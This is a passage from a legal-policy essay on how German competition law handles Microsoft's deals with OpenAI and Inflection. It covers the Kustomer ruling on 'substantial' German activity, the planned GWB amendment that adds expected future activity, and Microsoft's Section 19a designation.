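According to the law firm Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024), Microsoft defended the deal in Britain by arguing that the employees had resigned and signed individual contracts, and that the assets it had obtained were only "factors of production". The CMA disagreed and treated the deal as a merger, but cleared it because few people used Inflection's products. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but Inflection's turnover was too low for an EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission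 to take the case anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in *Illumina/Grail* that the Commission's broad use of such referrals was unlawful.

The Bundeskartellamt then had to decide whether to review the deal itself. It examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, and on 29 November 2024 it announced that the hiring and the agreements together amounted to a takeover. Microsoft had paid more than €400 million. But the Bundeskartellamt closed the case because it considered the number of Pi users in Germany, which it did not publish, too low.

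This was the second time in about a year that the authority had found a concentration between Microsoft and an AI start-up but no substantial operations in Germany. Mundt nevertheless presented the result as a success, because it showed that the law could cover "less traditional takeover plans in the digital sector". An earlier case gives his view some support. In 2017, the authority prohibited the ticket seller Eventim from merging with an artists' agency, Four Artists. Two years later, the agency's managing director and 27 of its 45 employees moved to a new Eventim subsidiary. Mundt called this "annoying" but said that Eventim did not have to notify the authority of the new subsidiary. The Inflection deal went further, since nearly the whole staff moved and Microsoft also obtained rights to the technology.

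The authority has also continued to find material competitive influence where an investor holds few shares or none. SZA's *Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 2. Halbjahr 2025* (2026) describes a case involving PSI, whose software controls electricity grids, and E.ON, an energy company and PSI's largest customer. E.ON bought no shares, but it signed an investment and framework agreement with PSI and PSI's new owner. The Bundeskartellamt concluded that E.ON could shape the software's development and therefore had to notify the agreement. Its reasoning about Microsoft and OpenAI was similar and was also based on money and contracts.

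German merger control does not cover every minority investment. In August 2025, the Bundeskartellamt decided that the investment firm TPG did not have to notify a minority stake in Techem, a company that meters heating and water use. TPG's additional rights were too weak for the authority to expect Techem to take TPG's interests into account. A passive investment in an AI start-up could fall outside review for the same reason. For a partnership as close as Microsoft's with OpenAI, though, the more likely obstacle to review is the start-up's lack of German business.

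### How much business in Germany is enough?

When the Bundeskartellamt closed the OpenAI and Inflection cases, the leading judgment on this condition was a 2022 ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf. It concerned Meta's purchase of Kustomer for about €1 billion. Kustomer was an American company that sold customer-service software to businesses and had minimal turnover in Germany. The court took a strict view of the condition and found that Kustomer's German operations were not substantial.

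On 17 June 2025, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reversed that reading. It first held that a target is active in Germany if its activity has a link to the country that is relevant to competition, so the test does not depend only on where its contract partners are based. Kustomer's clients used its software to communicate with their own customers, so Kustomer handled the data of people in Germany even if it had no contract with them. Processing that data was enough, because a buyer could technically gain access to it. Kustomer did not need an office in Germany or a direct relationship with those customers.

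The court then set a low bar for when such activity is substantial. According to SZA, it excluded only marginal activity. It also in principle ruled out turnover as a measure, including the ratio between a company's German and foreign sales. This is hard to reconcile with the special-engine example in the authorities' 2022 guidance, which relied on low German sales.

The ruling does not help where a company is not yet active in Germany. In its 2026 bill to amend the GWB (*Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*), the federal government describes current law as covering only what the target does at the time of notification. It adds that the court left open important questions about future activity.

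One can only infer how the earlier cases would be decided under the new standard. Inflection is the least clear. The Bundeskartellamt called Inflection's German operations "only minor", but minor operations may still be more than marginal. Without the number of users, one cannot tell whether the authority would now have to review the deal.

OpenAI's position in 2019 would almost certainly be the same as before. It had no commercial product, so it had no German customers to count, however low the threshold. OpenAI trained its models on text from the internet, some of which presumably came from Germany, but collecting public text for research is a much weaker link to a German market than Kustomer's processing of data as part of a service it sold to clients.

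For 2021, the answer is less certain. OpenAI had started selling developers access to its models in 2020, and some of those developers may have been in Germany. In 2023, the Bundeskartellamt found that this business was not substantial. Under the 2025 ruling, it would have to decide whether the business was more than marginal, and might reach a different conclusion. Even if it did, the 2021 agreement would have had to meet the other conditions for a duty to notify.

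### The planned amendment

The government wants the law to cover future business as well. Its bill keeps the €400 million threshold but broadens the requirement that the target be active in Germany to a substantial extent, adding "or is expected to become active in Germany to a substantial extent". This revives an idea the legislature dropped from the original threshold, as Noerr notes in *12th amendment to the German Competition Act*. The Monopolies Commission has called for a weaker link to Germany for years and in 2022 suggested dropping that requirement altogether.

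The law firm A&O Shearman, in *German Merger Control Amendments* (2026), pointed out that the government had cited Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI as a reason for the change. The government's explanatory notes name Microsoft/OpenAI and Microsoft/Inflection as deals that the Bundeskartellamt could not review because the target was not yet active in Germany or had too little business there. The government also says that some important deals escape review everywhere in the world. Inflection isn't a good example of that, because the CMA reviewed it.

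Under the notes, companies must also look ahead, but a reliable forecast will usually cover no more than two years. Depending on the industry, it can cover a longer period if there are clear indications, but should normally not exceed three to five years. A theoretical possibility of entering the German market is not enough, and the further a technology is from the market, the harder it will be to show that it will have an effect there. Experience with similar products in Germany can support a forecast. The government's typical case is a digital product that a company develops abroad but evidently intends for users worldwide.

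The ministry published its draft of the bill on 4 June 2026, and the government sent its own version to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 14 August. The Bundestag scheduled the first reading for 24 September, according to Hausding (2026) in *Kartellrechtsverfahren sollen effizienter und digitaler werden*. Experts disagreed about the reform at a hearing on 14 October, as Jeglinski (2026) reported in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*. It is unclear whether the Bundestag has voted since. The law firm BLOMSTEIN, writing in *Phase Zero* while the ministry's draft was still under consultation, expected the law to take effect in 2027 at the earliest, so the old rules most likely still apply in December 2026.

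### Closing a gap at the price of certainty

The argument for the change is based on the purpose of the threshold, which uses a high price as a sign of future importance. If the buyer can reasonably expect the company to become important in Germany too, it is odd that the authority must ignore this until the company has German users, by which time the deal is done.

Critics mainly object that companies will no longer know whether they have to notify. The German Federal Bar, BRAK (2026), expects "marked" uncertainty because companies would have to predict their business from criteria that courts can hardly review, such as closeness to the German market. It thinks the flexible time horizon makes this worse. In *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*, the industry federation BDI also criticizes the uncertainty. In *12th amendment to the German Act against Restraints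 of Competition*, the law firm CMS asks when expected activity is concrete enough to count. The Bundeskartellamt is supposed to answer this in revised guidance by the end of July 2027.

The technology industry's position is more mixed. In *Verfahrensvereinfachungen und -beschleunigungen im Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), the industry association Bitkom asked the government to reduce the uncertainty in the new wording but warned against gaps in protection in digital markets. Microsoft has a direct interest in the outcome, and its German subsidiary registered the reform as a lobbying subject in June 2024. The entry, *12. GWB Novelle* (2024), lists legal clarity as an aim, particularly on the notification thresholds, but states no position on future activity.

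The objection has some force because a company that guesses wrong and completes a notifiable deal risks a fine and void contracts. The authority would also judge the forecast when it already knows whether the product succeeded, and a start-up's rapid growth can look far more predictable in hindsight than it did to the investor.

In response, the government proposes a simpler procedure for deals that meet the transaction value threshold. Companies could submit a short notice instead of a full notification, and the deal would count as cleared if the Bundeskartellamt did not ask for more within two weeks. The government estimates that a notice would take a company 20 hours, compared with 60 for a full notification, and cost about €5,000 in legal advice instead of €15,000. It expects this threshold alone to cover about 32 deals a year, only two more than before, and about 30 of them to need just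 a notice.

These costs are trivial compared with a €400 million deal, so a company in doubt could submit a notice. The procedure would not make the forecast easier, but it would make a wrong forecast much less risky. The procedure is less useful for a contested deal between a large technology company and a promising start-up. The authority is supposed to demand a full notification unless an in-depth review is obviously out of the question, and A&O Shearman expects companies with tight schedules to prepare one in parallel anyway.

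### Would the new wording have caught the 2019 investment?

The change would probably not have required Microsoft to notify its investment, even though the government cites the partnership as a reason for it. Microsoft invested in July 2019, so the usual two-year forecast would have run until July 2021. The Bundeskartellamt later found that OpenAI still had no substantial operations in Germany in 2021, so even a perfect forecast would have led to the conclusion that Microsoft did not have to notify.

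A longer forecast would have had to look more than three years ahead to include ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The government's outer limit of three to five years could allow for that. But in 2019 OpenAI was a research company without a commercial product, and nobody had seen a chatbot spread around the world in a few months. Microsoft's $1 billion investment shows that it expected something valuable to emerge, but not that it could foresee what the product would be or when Germans would use it.

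The 2021 agreement would have been a better candidate. By then, developers in many countries could buy access to OpenAI's models, and a two-year forecast would have reached into 2023. The new wording could have changed the outcome if Microsoft gained its influence only in 2021, one of the two dates the Bundeskartellamt left open.

A comparable investment in 2026 would be easier to bring under German merger control than the original. ChatGPT and its competitors have shown how quickly such products reach Germany, and the government explicitly accepts experience with similar products as a basis for a forecast. If a large technology company paid €1 billion for influence over a new AI lab that planned to release a chatbot within a year, it would struggle to argue that German users were only a theoretical possibility. An investment in a lab that planned years of research before its first product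 could still fall outside merger control.

According to Noerr, Mundt also wanted to lower the threshold from €400 million to €300 million, but the government did not take up the proposal. The lower threshold would have made no difference for Microsoft's 2019 investment or for Inflection, since both exceeded €400 million.

Another approach would let the authority call in individual deals below the thresholds, as authorities in Italy and Sweden can. This would avoid the need for a forecast, but Mundt is skeptical because companies would not know in advance whether their deal was safe. Germany already has a narrower version in Section 32f GWB, which lets the Bundeskartellamt order a company to notify smaller acquisitions in a sector that it has investigated. It first used this power in November 2025, when it ordered the Rethmann group, which owns the waste company Remondis, to notify certain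 purchases for three years. The order covers only targets with at least €100,000 of turnover in the relevant waste businesses. To use the power against Microsoft, the authority would first have to investigate an AI sector, and an order with a similar minimum would still miss a start-up without sales.

### Microsoft's conduct under Section 19a

Section 19a GWB, in force since January 2021, gives the Bundeskartellamt stronger powers over the conduct of a few very large companies, but it does not apply to acquisitions. The authority must first designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". It can then prohibit particular practices by that company, unless the company shows that they are objectively justified.

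The Bundeskartellamt opened its proceeding against Microsoft in March 2023 and designated the company under Section 19a GWB on 27 September 2024, for five years. It explains in *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024) that the designation rests mainly on how Microsoft's products reinforce one another. Windows and Office are standard in companies and public offices, many of Microsoft's products now run in its cloud, and the company has used its established position to enter new markets quickly. The authority cites the videoconferencing software Teams as one example.

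In this reasoning, the authority cites the OpenAI partnership as an example of how a strong cloud business allows Microsoft to work with innovative AI suppliers and sell their models through Azure. Mundt said that Microsoft had consolidated its position in cloud computing and AI partly by "entering into cooperations". Although the Bundeskartellamt could not review the partnership as a merger, it could count it as evidence of Microsoft's power. It also relied on much other evidence, and would almost certainly have designated Microsoft without OpenAI.

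Section 19a(2) lists the practices that the Bundeskartellamt can prohibit a designated company from using. They include favoring its own products when it controls other companies' access to customers, tying one product to another to expand quickly into a new market, using data to keep competitors out, and making it hard for other products to work with its own. In AI, the authority could, for example, examine whether Microsoft tied its Copilot assistant to Office in a way that harmed competing assistants, or treated OpenAI's models better on Azure than those of other developers. The Bundeskartellamt has not accused Microsoft of either.

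The power is useful because the German designation applies to all of Microsoft, including Azure, Office and Copilot. When the authority made its decision, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes fixed duties on large platforms, covered only Microsoft's Windows and LinkedIn. The German designation also covers Microsoft's subsidiaries, but OpenAI is not one. The authority could therefore stop Microsoft from favoring OpenAI's models but could not use the designation to regulate OpenAI's own conduct.

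The Bundeskartellamt does not appear to have opened a conduct case against Microsoft under Section 19a since designating the company. When it announced the designation, it had not decided whether to open one. The only Section 19a case in SZA's review of the second half of 2025 is against Apple, and Nicolas does not list Microsoft among the central topics of the authority's 2025/26 annual report. The authority may be looking into Microsoft without having announced it, but more than two years of the five-year designation have passed.
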